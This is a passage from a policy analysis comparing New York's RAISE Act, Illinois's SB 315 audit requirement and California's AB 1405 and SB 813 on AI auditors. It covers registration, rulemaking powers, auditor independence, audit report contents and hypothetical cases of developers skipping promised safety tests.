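New York's law applies only to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, a territorial limit that SB 53 lacks. A chatbot available nationwide clearly operates in New York, but the law might not cover a model that a company trains and uses only inside its California offices, even though the internal-use summaries are meant to cover that kind of model. The phrase "in part" may extend the law to such a model if engineers in a Manhattan office help build it. The Future of Privacy Forum suggests that the territorial limit could help New York's law survive a constitutional challenge, because courts can strike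 down state laws that unduly burden interstate commerce.

New York added an exemption for academic research at its accredited universities and for Empire AI, a research consortium. It left out two passages in which California encourages but does not require developers to follow industry best practice in their disclosures and to report incidents involving models below the computing threshold.

### The new office and its register

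California sends safety reports to its emergency services agency, while New York created an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which supervises financial companies. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that the department has been a leader in cybersecurity regulation for almost a decade and may seek a similar role in AI.

The office is called Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT. The Business Council of New York State's *2026 State of the State Summary* (2026) lists it among Hochul's plans for the year, and she announced it in July, according to WXXI News' *Hochul order puts large data centers on hold in NY* (2026). Two months later, the office hired its first full-time employee, deputy director Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer and former head of compliance at the AI security company Theta Lake (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time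 hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026).

Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that DIGIT opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). DIGIT receives the filings and can penalize companies that fail to register or pay, while the Attorney General sues companies that break their frameworks, fail to file reports or make misleading statements.

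From 1 January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without a current disclosure statement and payment of its share of the office's costs. The statement lists:

- the company's names, its principal address and the address of each New York office;
- its significant owners;
- three people who will answer questions from the government.

The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if it transfers ownership of the model or the information changes materially.

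Under the ownership rule, private companies must disclose much more than public ones. A privately held developer must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did so in the previous five years. If the developer or its ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold is 50%. A laboratory inside a listed group might therefore name only its parent, while an independent one would have to name its main investors and file again when a new one bought a large stake. DIGIT must publish a list of the companies that have filed. The act keeps contact details off that list but does not mention ownership information, so it is unclear whether that information will be public.

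Registration resembles a license, except that the act gives DIGIT no express power to refuse a company that files and pays. The penalty for not filing is light. After notice and a hearing, it is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. Wiley Rein reads the act as also letting the Attorney General seek the larger penalties for a missing statement.

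Large developers could end up paying more toward the act's administration than in penalties. They must cover the direct and indirect costs of administering it in "pro rata shares", but the act does not specify whether the shares depend on revenue, the number of models or only the number of companies. If the program cost $5 million a year and five companies split it equally, each would pay $1 million, as much as the maximum penalty for a first violation. The arrangement does give the office funding that does not depend on the state's general budget.

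DIGIT may pass incident reports and risk summaries to other government bodies, and must consider sending them to the Attorney General. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing such reports confidentially between states through a platform that financial regulators already have.

### Whistleblowers and the mistaken audit claim

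The amended act has no whistleblower section, the largest part of SB 53 that New York did not copy. The first draft, the March 2025 print of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), protected any employee of a large developer who told the company or the Attorney General about an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm, even if the company had broken no law. It also protected contractors, unpaid advisors and corporate officers who worked on those risks. This was broader than California's protection, which covers only employees responsible for handling the risk of critical safety incidents. The bill no longer had the section by June.

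A safety researcher in New York who reports a danger must therefore rely on other employment law, which the RAISE Act leaves in place. Spangler reports that in September 2026 James's office publicized a whistleblower portal for technology workers. A portal gives employees somewhere to send a report, but no added legal protection if the company fires them for it.

The enacted RAISE Act does not require developers to audit themselves or hire an outside auditor, though some coverage says it requires audits. JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes the act as making large developers "audit safety and security protocols" before they can deploy a model. The March 2025 draft required a yearly independent audit, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill in June, and the law that replaced the bill did not restore it. The term "safety and security protocol" also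 comes from the earlier bill, which the amendment repealed.

The mistake is easy to make because the final act, like SB 53, requires large developers to report on their use of outside evaluators, though it does not require them to hire any.

### Section 1429 and the power to write new rules

The most important difference from California may be Section 1429 of the act. In the New York State Senate's final text, this section authorizes the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the act. It also provides that the office "may consider additional reporting or publication requirements" if it decides they would serve safety and transparency. SB 53 gives no agency a comparable power.

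The first power lets DIGIT define terms that appear in both states' laws. It could specify how much description counts as "in detail", or how large a change to a model must be before the developer must publish a new transparency report. If DIGIT required every framework to state the test score at which a company adds safeguards against biological weapons, New York's framework duty would be much stricter than California's, even though the wording of the two statutes would still be almost the same.

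The second power could add new duties. The section's examples include requiring companies to provide information after a critical safety incident and to send their frameworks to the office. The first would fill a gap, because an initial incident report must include only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. After 72 hours a company may know little more than that, and the act allows but does not require it to file an amended report later. A rule could require a full account within, say, 60 days.

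The scope of this second power is open to argument. The act uses the word "consider", which Morrison Foerster reads as allowing the office to "impose" additional requirements. A company fighting a new rule could argue that the office may only think about such requirements and perhaps recommend them. The state has the better argument, because the sentence is in a section titled "Rulemaking authority", directly after a general power to make rules, and the office doesn't need this power to recommend changes, since it can do so in the annual report it must produce from 2028. Still, a court might notice that the legislature could have written "adopt" but didn't.

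Even on the state's reading, section 1429 covers reporting and publication, so it would probably not support a rule that banned a release, required a particular safety test or made companies hire auditors. DIGIT could more plausibly require a company to hand over an audit report it already had. DIGIT could not lower the computing or revenue thresholds, because they are in the statute.

Davis Polk notes that DIGIT must also put its rules through notice and comment, which means publishing a proposal and letting companies and the public respond before adopting it. DIGIT could act more quickly by adding questions to the disclosure statement, which must contain "all the information required by the office". A court might object, though, if the questions had little to do with identifying the company.

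The Reason Foundation criticized the June bill's "unreasonable risk" standard for giving the executive branch too much discretion. The amendment removed that standard, but its rulemaking section restored some discretion by letting an executive office expand what companies must disclose without another vote of the legislature. The June bill had given no agency a general power to make rules.

DIGIT does not appear to have proposed any rule under section 1429 by early December 2026. Its visible work has been hiring and registration. Spangler reports that Hochul said in September that the state could also look into safeguards such as a "kill switch" to shut down an AI system. Requiring one would probably take a new law, because a shutdown mechanism is neither a report nor a publication.

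## Illinois's SB 315: the annual outside audit

Legislators in California and New York both put an outside audit requirement in their frontier AI bills and then removed it. California's SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but amendments of 5 September 2025 removed them, 24 days before Governor Newsom signed the bill. The California Legislature's analysis lists the deletion without explaining it. The same amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections, so removing the audits was probably one of several concessions.

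The March 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act required a yearly audit, but legislators removed that requirement by June. According to the New York State Senate's text, the bill as introduced also required a developer to write its safety protocol in enough detail for a third party "to readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed it, which would have made auditing easier. Illinois brought back the audit, but none of the three enacted laws requires that level of detail.

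### How the audit survived in Illinois

When SB 315 was introduced in January 2025, it made only technical changes to the Predatory Loan Prevention Act, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including testing requirement*. Illinois legislators often keep such placeholder bills and insert new text later so that they don't have to restart the procedure.

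Senator Mary Edly-Allen already had a frontier AI bill with the same title as the eventual act. Its official synopsis, in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3312*, mentions a safety framework, incident reports and penalties, but no audit. On 11 May 2026 she filed an amendment that replaced the whole text of SB 315 with frontier AI rules, including an audit requirement.

That first audit clause, in the Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), would have started audits in January 2027. It required auditors to follow "best practices" but not to have any particular qualifications. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, told a committee he saw nothing to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor" (Schweikert, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*, 2026).

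Edly-Allen filed a much longer version of the bill on 19 May. It delayed the audits until 2028 and added rules on auditors' competence, independence, pay and handling of secrets. According to Schweikert, the amendments that week drew on requests from the state's emergency management agency, Senate Republicans, Anthropic and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. Anthropic, which expects to be audited, therefore had some part in setting the audit's terms.

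The Senate passed the bill 52–5 on 21 May, and the House passed it 110–0 on 27 May, 16 days after the audit clause first appeared. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* lists sponsors from both parties, including Curran. Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes him as saying that Congress and the president "ought to be passing similar legislation".

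Published summaries of the act are unreliable on both small and large points. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) dates the signing to 7 July, while *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) gives 6 July. More seriously, PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Law Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* (2026) describes the law as forcing companies to prove that their systems are safe before release, but the enacted text contains no such requirement.

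### The case for and against the audit

Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill. In a statement quoted in Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026), Anthropic said the bill makes a baseline of practices that leading laboratories "already follow voluntarily". Anthropic listed safety frameworks, transparent reporting and whistleblower protection among these practices, but not outside compliance audits. OpenAI praised the bill as "reverse federalism", in which states lead the way to a national framework.

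Technology trade associations opposed SB 315, mostly because of the audit. In June, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) asked Pritzker to veto it. CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) argues that Illinois should first find out whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how the state would hold them accountable and whether they need licenses. The letter cites Virginia and Connecticut, which chose to study outside verification before requiring it. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA) likewise told Edly-Allen that there were too few qualified auditors and no consensus on standards.

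NetChoice, another trade association, requested a veto but would accept the removal of the audit clause alone (*Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, 2026). Its vice president Amy Bos made the group's fullest argument in her testimony to the House, also titled *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). She argued that neither the auditors nor the standards they would need exist yet, so companies could face penalties of up to $3 million for failing to meet a requirement they cannot meet. She also objected to a ban on releases that pose an "unreasonable catastrophic risk" and to a definition of child safety risk, but the enacted law contains neither.

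Her main objection conflates auditing standards with safety standards for models. The act requires audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase comes from financial auditing, where it refers to established professional rules on matters such as planning, evidence and independence. Those rules can guide an auditor checking whether a company did what it promised. Nobody has agreed on how safe a frontier model should be, or which tests would show it, but an auditor can find out whether a promised test took place without that agreement.

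The objection is stronger when the promise is vague. If a company promises "appropriate" testing, someone has to decide what was appropriate, and no auditing standard will settle that. Schweikert reports that after the May rewrite, Ninia Linero of the trade association TechNet warned the Senate committee that Illinois would be asking private firms to make "highly subjective determinations" about AI safety compliance.

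The shortage of auditors may also be less severe than the opponents suggest. Only a few companies are likely to count as large frontier developers in 2028, so auditors would have to complete perhaps half a dozen audits a year, and they have had almost 18 months' notice. Still, the act makes no exception for a developer that cannot find a qualified auditor. An auditor with so few possible clients would also have a strong reason to keep each of them happy.

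Jeremy Kudon, who leads a coalition of AI start-ups called the American Innovators Network, objected that the audit would be expensive for companies with few or no lawyers. That is a weak argument because the audit applies only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, although he replied that $500 million will not be much money as the industry grows. His stronger objection was that companies had backed the idea of three states adopting one framework, and the audit departed from it.

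### Hiring the auditor

Section 10(d) of SB 315, as enacted, requires a large frontier developer to "annually retain" a third party to audit it. The duty begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. For example, a company that already has a frontier model and whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2028 would qualify on 1 January 2029, so its audit duty would begin on 1 April 2029.

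The act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish. The Illinois framework duty also begins on 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started work that month would have almost no record of compliance with it to examine, but could check the transparency reports the company published during 2027. Audit reports that cover a full year under the framework duty probably won't appear until 2029.

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. An accounting firm that has contracted with AI safety specialists would probably qualify. But the developer chooses its own auditor, and Illinois neither licenses auditors nor approves the choice. California's SB 813 and AB 1405 address this gap for that state.

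A developer may not hire an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. The act does not define "financial interest", so it is less clear whether the rule excludes a firm that also earns fees from the developer for consulting or for testing its models.

The developer pays for the audit but may not make the payment or its size depend on the results, for example by offering a bonus for a clean report. The act has no rule on how long an auditor serves or when a developer may replace one, so a developer that dislikes an auditor's report can hire someone else the following year.

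### What the auditor may see

The developer must give the auditor access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. The auditor can therefore see what the company redacted from its public framework. This is the auditor's biggest advantage over an outside group such as the Midas Project, which had to base its complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex on public documents.

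In return, the developer may impose security rules to protect its trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It can:

- restrict note-taking and copying;
- stop the auditor from keeping or removing materials;
- require the auditor to read them on the company's premises;
- require confidentiality.

Such rules make sense because the records of a biological-weapons test might help someone build a weapon, and a stolen description of a company's defenses would be useful to hackers.

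The company's security rules could also make the audit harder to do properly. Financial auditors keep working papers so that others can later check how they reached their conclusions. An auditor who could not take notes or keep copies would struggle to do this. The act does not settle whether the company's security rules or the auditing standards take precedence.

The word "materials" covers documents and data, but the act does not mention interviews with staff or access to the model. If a test record is missing, the auditor may need to ask the engineers whether they lost the result or never ran the test. An uncooperative developer could refuse, arguing that it owes the auditor only the files, though the auditor might then report how little it was able to review.

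### What the audit report contains

The act requires the auditor to produce a report with seven elements:

1. a description of whether the developer has "substantially complied" with section 10;
2. any material deviations from section 10, with an explanation and rationale for each, and recommendations for improving compliance;
3. a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including whether it has put senior staff in charge of compliance and given them real authority;
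4. a list of the people who worked on the audit;
5. the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts of interest, and any conflicts among those people;
6. the methods of the audit and the nature of the information the auditor reviewed;
7. the lead auditor's signature, certifying the results.

The first two elements are weaker than in the draft of 11 May, which required the auditor to list "any identified instances of noncompliance". Under the final text, an auditor can leave out deviations that are not material, and can find that a company substantially complied even though it broke some of its commitments. The act does not define "material" or "substantially", so each auditor will have to decide how to apply them.

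The sixth element helps readers judge how much to trust a favorable report. An auditor who inspected test logs and release records has stronger evidence than one who read the company's policies and accepted a manager's word that staff had followed them. Both might reach the same conclusion, but a careful reader could tell which audit had the stronger evidence.

### Whether the state sees the full report

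Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. It must send the redacted copy to the Attorney General and to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which administers the act. The developer makes the redactions, following the same rules as for its other published documents.

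State officials can request access to the report, but the act gives them only a version "with redactions". Under the first draft, they would have seen the report with redactions only where federal law required them. The Illinois General Assembly's second amendment let the developer withhold trade secrets and the other protected categories from the state as well as from the public. Schweikert does not attribute this change to any of the groups that asked for amendments.

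Section 15 also suggests that the state will sometimes have the full text. It exempts "any unredacted version" of an audit report that the Attorney General or the agency possesses from the Freedom of Information Act, the state's public records law. The second amendment added this exemption at the same time as it narrowed the state's access, so the exemption is not left over from the earlier draft. The legislators probably expected that a company might hand over a full report voluntarily, or that the Attorney General might obtain one as evidence in a lawsuit. Section 15 is a poor guide to their intentions, though, because its list of exemptions contains a wrong cross-reference. It refers to whistleblower reports under section 30, but the whistleblower rules are in section 20.

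The developer must keep an unredacted copy for as long as a frontier model is deployed and for five years afterwards, so the evidence should survive until any court case. But the act gives the officials who enforce it no routine right to read that copy, so in an ordinary year they will see the same redacted document as everyone else. If they suspect that a redaction conceals a broken commitment, they will have to persuade the developer to reveal the text or use legal powers outside the audit clause.

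### What the auditor has to judge

The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning section 10, which includes the duty to write, publish and follow a safety framework and the rules on transparency reports, summaries of internal risk and redactions. The duty to report critical safety incidents to the state, the registration rules and the whistleblower protections are in other sections, so the audit does not cover them. An auditor would look at incident reporting only if the developer had made commitments about it in its framework.

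Section 10 also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Read literally, the audit clause requires the auditor to consider whether the company's public statements, including interviews and blog posts, were misleading. This is probably the most subjective part of the audit, and few auditors are likely to look for such statements unless a complaint has identified one.

The law firm Akerman says the audit is meant to check whether developers are "actually adhering to their stated protocols". The auditor does not have to judge whether those protocols are strict enough.

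Alder promises in its framework that before each release, staff will test whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon. In 2028 Alder releases three models. It tests the first and third but skips the second because that release is running late. The auditor compares the release dates with the test records and finds no test record for the second model.

The auditor should report this as a material deviation, since the missing test concerns a danger named in the definition of catastrophic risk. The report must explain what happened and why, and should recommend improvements, perhaps a rule that nobody can release a model until the test result is on file. The auditor must also decide whether Alder substantially complied overall, and competent auditors could disagree about that. One might give most weight to the many commitments Alder kept, while another might think skipping a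 weapons test outweighs them.

Alder's legal position is the same whichever auditor it hired. The Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation from any large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". The penalty section has no exception for substantial compliance. If Alder claimed in its transparency report for the second model that the test had taken place, that false statement could be a further violation.

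In its framework, Birch promises that senior staff will meet before each release, discuss whether the model could give expert-level help with a weapon, and add safeguards if they agree that it could. It does not promise any biological test. Birch also releases three models in 2028. It holds all three meetings and keeps minutes, but runs no tests.

The auditor reports that Birch substantially complied and lists no deviations. The auditor may think Birch is being reckless, but the act asks only for recommendations for improving compliance, and Birch has complied. The auditor would have a deviation to report if the framework had left out one of the ten required subjects, for instance by describing no threshold for dangerous capabilities. But Birch has described a threshold and a way of assessing it, however poor the method is.

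Alder therefore receives a worse report than Birch, although Alder tested two of its models and Birch tested none. The same problem exists under SB 53, where a company can protect itself by promising little. An audit makes the problem worse in one respect, because failures to keep precise promises are more likely to be discovered. But it also makes those promises more credible. Without an auditor, Alder could probably have skipped the test without anyone outside the company finding out, so the public would have had little reason to believe its framework.

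Suppose instead that Alder had promised to test its models "where appropriate". The auditor would have to decide whether it was appropriate to skip the second test. Records from the time might help, because a memo explaining that the second model was a smaller version of the first would be more convincing than an excuse the company thought of during the audit. Without records, the auditor would have to rely mostly on personal judgment, which was Linero's objection.

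The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, which depended on the wording of OpenAI's framework, would have put an auditor in a similar position. With access to internal documents, the auditor could have found out how OpenAI's staff understood the disputed rule before the release. That would have been valuable evidence about whether OpenAI's reading was sincere, but the auditor would still have had to choose an interpretation or report that the text was ambiguous. And since the audit is annual, the answer might have come many months after the model went into use.

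### Other differences from California

From January 2027, Illinois requires a large developer's transparency report to summarize the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, but the act does not require it to have a framework until 2028. In practice, companies will use their California framework. A developer that broke its framework in 2027 could face a penalty in California, but its duty to follow the framework under Illinois law would not yet have begun.

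Illinois also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports "in a machine-readable format to facilitate verification of model claims". If every company published its test results as structured data, researchers could compare them automatically. But the act doesn't define the format, so a company might argue that an ordinary PDF qualifies because software can read its text. A system card can meet the content requirements for a transparency report, but the act doesn't clearly exempt it from the format requirement.

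Illinois's AI law has nearly the same whistleblower protections as California's, and they cover only employees who handle incident risk. Illinois also amends its general Whistleblower Act to forbid employers from retaliating against any employee who discloses a violation of the AI law in good faith, no matter who receives the disclosure. This could help the audit, because the narrower protections apply only to disclosures made to listed recipients, and the auditor is not one of them. An engineer who told the auditor about a skipped test would probably have to rely on the broader protection.

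The act also prevents local governments from regulating frontier models. Under the Illinois constitution, larger municipalities such as Chicago have "home rule", a general power to legislate on their own affairs. Section 35 makes the regulation of frontier models "an exclusive power and function of the State", so Chicago could not impose its own safety framework or audit. According to the California Legislature's analysis, the September 2025 amendments to California's SB 53 also preempted local regulation of frontier models.

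An earlier version of section 35 would also have barred home rule municipalities from regulating how businesses disclose their use of AI to consumers. The Illinois General Assembly's third amendment deleted that provision. A city could probably still require a shop to tell customers they are talking to a chatbot, as long as the rule did not amount to regulating the frontier model behind it.

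## California's SB 813 and AB 1405: who may act as an AI auditor

Illinois will require audits from 2028 but does not license auditors. On 9 September 2026, California Governor Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, although the state's frontier law, SB 53, still does not require developers to hire one. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a compulsory register for some auditors. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates an optional state designation, "independent verification organization" (IVO), for auditors with expertise in assessing AI risks.

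California's new requirements apply to auditors. SB 813 expressly does not require any developer to undergo an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "California's new audit requirements".

| | AB 1405 (California) | SB 813 (California) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must a large frontier developer have an audit? | No | No | Yes, every year |
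| Who may audit? | Only registered auditors, for audits tied to state law | No restriction | Any competent third party with no financial interest in the developer |
| Does the state vet auditors? | No, beyond registration | Yes, if they apply | No |
| Main date | 1 January 2029 | 1 January 2028 | 1 January 2028 |

### A compulsory register from 2029

The final text, which CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces, puts the Government Operations Agency in charge of the register of AI auditors. The agency must open it by 1 January 2029, and from that day nobody may "offer, sell, or conduct" a covered AI audit without registering. An earlier version set the date two years sooner.

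A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems for an AI model "that are necessary for compliance with state law". Checking whether a company ran the tests it committed to in its safety framework would count, because SB 53 requires the company to follow its framework, but testing whether the model can help someone make a pathogen probably would not. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, an article by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, describes the law as barring unregistered people from conducting "an AI audit", which is broader than the law's text.

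The register also covers audits of other kinds of AI. In July, for example, legislators were considering requiring a yearly independent audit of companion chatbots in SB 1119. Newsom signed that bill the day after AB 1405, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*. If the final law kept the audit requirement, the auditor would have to be registered from 2029.

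To register under AB 1405, an auditor must pay an annual fee, describe its services and procedures, and list its certifications and the California laws under which it audits. The act requires no exam or minimum experience. The next-door neighbor whom John Curran imagined as an auditor in Illinois could probably register in California too, but he could not conduct an audit without a team that had the necessary knowledge and skills. The agency can adopt stricter professional standards later.

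Registered auditors must also follow rules on independence:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable audit fee does not count.
- It may not evaluate its own work, including an assessment that it designed or carried out for the company.
- Nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the company until their part in it is over.
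- An auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the company in the matter under audit.

Illinois leaves open whether an auditor may also earn fees for testing the developer's models. California's ban on evaluating one's own work partly answers that question, since an organization that ran a developer's biological-weapons tests could not then audit those tests. A draft of the California law barred auditors from working for an audited company for 12 months after the audit, but the final law lets them accept a job there as soon as the audit ends.

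Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their own profession's rules, including the attestation standards of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA). Those standards apply when an accountant reports on something other than financial statements, such as whether a company complied with a law.

The act imposes no fines. If a registered auditor breaks the rules, the agency can remove it from the register, after notice and a chance to correct the problem, and can refer the case to the Attorney General. Complaints against accountants go to the state accountancy board. The act specifies no consequence for someone who never registers, because the removal clause applies only to registered auditors. The Attorney General could perhaps treat unregistered auditing as an unlawful business practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

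### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

SB 813 began as a bill on how long occupational therapists must keep client records, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In March 2025 McNerney replaced that text with a proposal for private certifiers called multistakeholder regulatory organizations. The Attorney General would designate these organizations to certify AI models and applications, and certification would protect companies from some lawsuits.

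To show how far this protection went, Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) describes a company that puts certified self-driving software into its cars despite noticing serious safety problems. One of the cars kills a pedestrian, and the family sues. Their chances would have changed with each version of the bill:

- **March 2025:** Certification was a complete defense unless the misconduct was intentional, so the family would probably have lost against both the car company and the software's developer.
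- **May 2025:** The court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care, but the family could have overcome this with contrary evidence. The car company no longer had any special protection.
- **Final law:** If someone audited the software under a standard the state has identified, that fact is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

The committee's analysis argued that the original defense would leave developers with little financial reason to look for new dangers after certification, and warned that certifiers competing for customers would be tempted to lower their standards. Fathom, the organization sponsoring the bill, told the committee that probably only a handful of organizations had the expertise to become certifiers and that it was one of them, so it had its own interest in the bill.

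The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts can already consider whether a company met a sound private standard. By that reasoning, a special defense would mainly help companies that met a poor standard. The final wording nearly restates what the attorneys described as existing law.

The bill stalled in 2025 even with the weaker presumption, after Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813* (2025) warned of possible costs to the Department of Justice and the courts. Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman then said that a 2026 version would change the type of legal protection offered, as Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported. By January 2026, the bill no longer included the presumption. The most likely reason is continued opposition from consumer and child-safety groups, some of which had urged McNerney to remove any liability shield.

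The January version of SB 813 had a new state commission choose the certifiers (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). By July, the bill also had the commission write two levels of standard, one for complying with state law and one for substantially exceeding it (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813*, 2026). The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven commissioners could not have the expertise to judge AI in every industry. Legislators then dropped the commission and the two levels. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) places the final text below a summary that still describes the commission.

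Under that final text, the Government Operations Agency must publish criteria and application requirements for IVOs by 1 January 2028. It must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, and report the groups' findings to the legislature. Applicants must submit the benchmarks, metrics and methods they propose to use. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO.

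BSA, a software industry association, objected in August that the bill set "few objective minimum qualifications" for IVOs. That is a fair criticism. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. But apart from banning payments that depend on the results, the statute lets the agency decide what applicants must do to meet these criteria.

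McNerney's office calls the system "voluntary" in a release on the California State Senate website. Since an IVO's assessment no longer protects a developer from lawsuits, a developer would probably pay for one mainly to persuade customers and officials that its models were safe.

### Virginia's study and the order of the steps

Virginia's HB 797 directs the state's Joint Commission on Technology and Science to study how a state agency could license IVOs, and to recommend legislation. Virginia does not yet regulate auditors or require audits. The Transparency Coalition expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027 if the study goes as intended. A license would go further than California's register if it required auditors to prove their competence before working, as licenses usually do. TechNet, a trade association, warned California's legislators that Ohio and Connecticut were also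 developing their own systems and that developers might face conflicting sets of "best practices".

Industry groups have objected both to requiring audits first and to regulating auditors first. In its veto request, CCIA asked Illinois to study auditors before requiring audits, while BSA told California to decide where outside verification is necessary before creating a system to govern the verifiers.

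The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection concluded that California's audit bills had failed mainly because nobody had settled who may audit and what standards auditors must apply. Its evidence was a letter opposing AB 1405 from four business groups, including CCIA, which called the AI auditing profession "virtually non-existent". Their objection may be partly a pretext, since AB 1405 was meant to solve that problem. Firms are unlikely to train auditors without demand for audits, so Illinois's audit requirement will probably do more to create the profession than California's register will.

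### Whether an Illinois auditor must register in California

Suppose in 2029 a developer in San Francisco hires a Chicago firm for its Illinois audit. Neither state's law addresses this case directly, so any answer is an inference from the wording.

The firm could argue that AB 1405 concerns only audits under California law. "State law" in a California statute would normally mean California law, and a registering auditor must list only the "California laws or regulations" under which it conducts covered audits. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes an early version as setting standards for auditing under "any state statutes", but that phrase probably also meant California statutes.

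The stronger reading, however, is that the definition of a covered audit depends on what the auditor examines, not on which law requires the audit. The Chicago firm will examine whether the developer follows its safety framework, which is almost certainly the one SB 53 also requires it to follow. The controls it examines are therefore necessary for compliance with California law, even if the developer ordered the audit only to satisfy Illinois.

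Auditors will probably also do some of the work in California, because Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to read sensitive materials on the company's premises. A firm that did all its work from Chicago would have a better argument that California's rule does not apply to it.

AB 1405 also has an exemption that might cover Illinois audits. The act does not "impede, delay, or otherwise affect" an audit required by "any other statute" that becomes operative before "the effective dates of this chapter". Illinois's audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, before AB 1405's registration requirement starts but after the act takes effect, presumably on 1 January 2027, the usual date for California laws signed in 2026. The plural "dates" suggests that the registration date counts, in which case Illinois audits might be exempt. But a court could decide that "any other statute" means only California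 statutes.

The Chicago firm would therefore be wise to register, although it might not have to. Registration should be fairly cheap, because the fees cannot exceed the agency's reasonable costs. Audits that finish in 2028 do not require registration under any interpretation.

If the Illinois audit is a covered audit, AB 1405 will also require the firm to keep the documentation that supports its results for ten years. SB 315 lets a developer forbid its auditor to copy or keep materials, so the firm could follow both laws only if the developer did not use that power in full. In negotiations, the firm could argue that it would break California law by accepting terms that stopped it from keeping the required documentation. Its report would also have to disclose any material gaps in its access, so a developer that refused to let it interview engineers might have that refusal reported.

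### Whether California can supply Illinois's auditing standards

SB 315 does not name the "generally accepted auditing standards" that its auditors must follow, and California's laws do little to fill this gap because they also rely on standards that others are supposed to have written. AB 1405 directs auditors to follow "widely recognized industry standards" where appropriate ones exist, and SB 813 directs the agency to consider existing standards and, where practicable, align its criteria with them.

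The July version of SB 813 would have been more useful to Illinois, because the commission would have written standards for checking compliance with state law. The final law mostly concerns who qualifies as an IVO. A developer could cite its auditor's designation as evidence for a different Illinois condition, that an auditor have "demonstrated competence". The evidence would be imperfect, because the designation recognizes expertise in assessing a model's risks, and an IVO need not conduct compliance audits.

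Accounting firms can qualify as AI auditors most easily. An accountant who follows the AICPA's code and attestation standards can satisfy most of AB 1405's rules, and could reasonably argue that standards used by accountants across the country are "generally accepted" in Illinois too.

For other auditors, much will depend on what the first few firms do. SB 315 gives California's choices no legal weight, and one state's approval does not make a standard generally accepted. But there will be few frontier audits, mostly of California companies, so a standard identified by California's agency could quickly become the usual one. The agency's criteria are due on 1 January 2028, the day Illinois's audit duty begins, so developers may have to choose their first auditors before California has designated any.

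## What earlier outside reviews found

Illinois's first compliance audits are not due until 2028, but outsiders have already checked some of what AI companies write about themselves. The most thorough attempt was in 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent eleven weeks studying Anthropic from the inside. The record is longer for hiring software, because New York City has required employers to publish bias audits of it since 2023.

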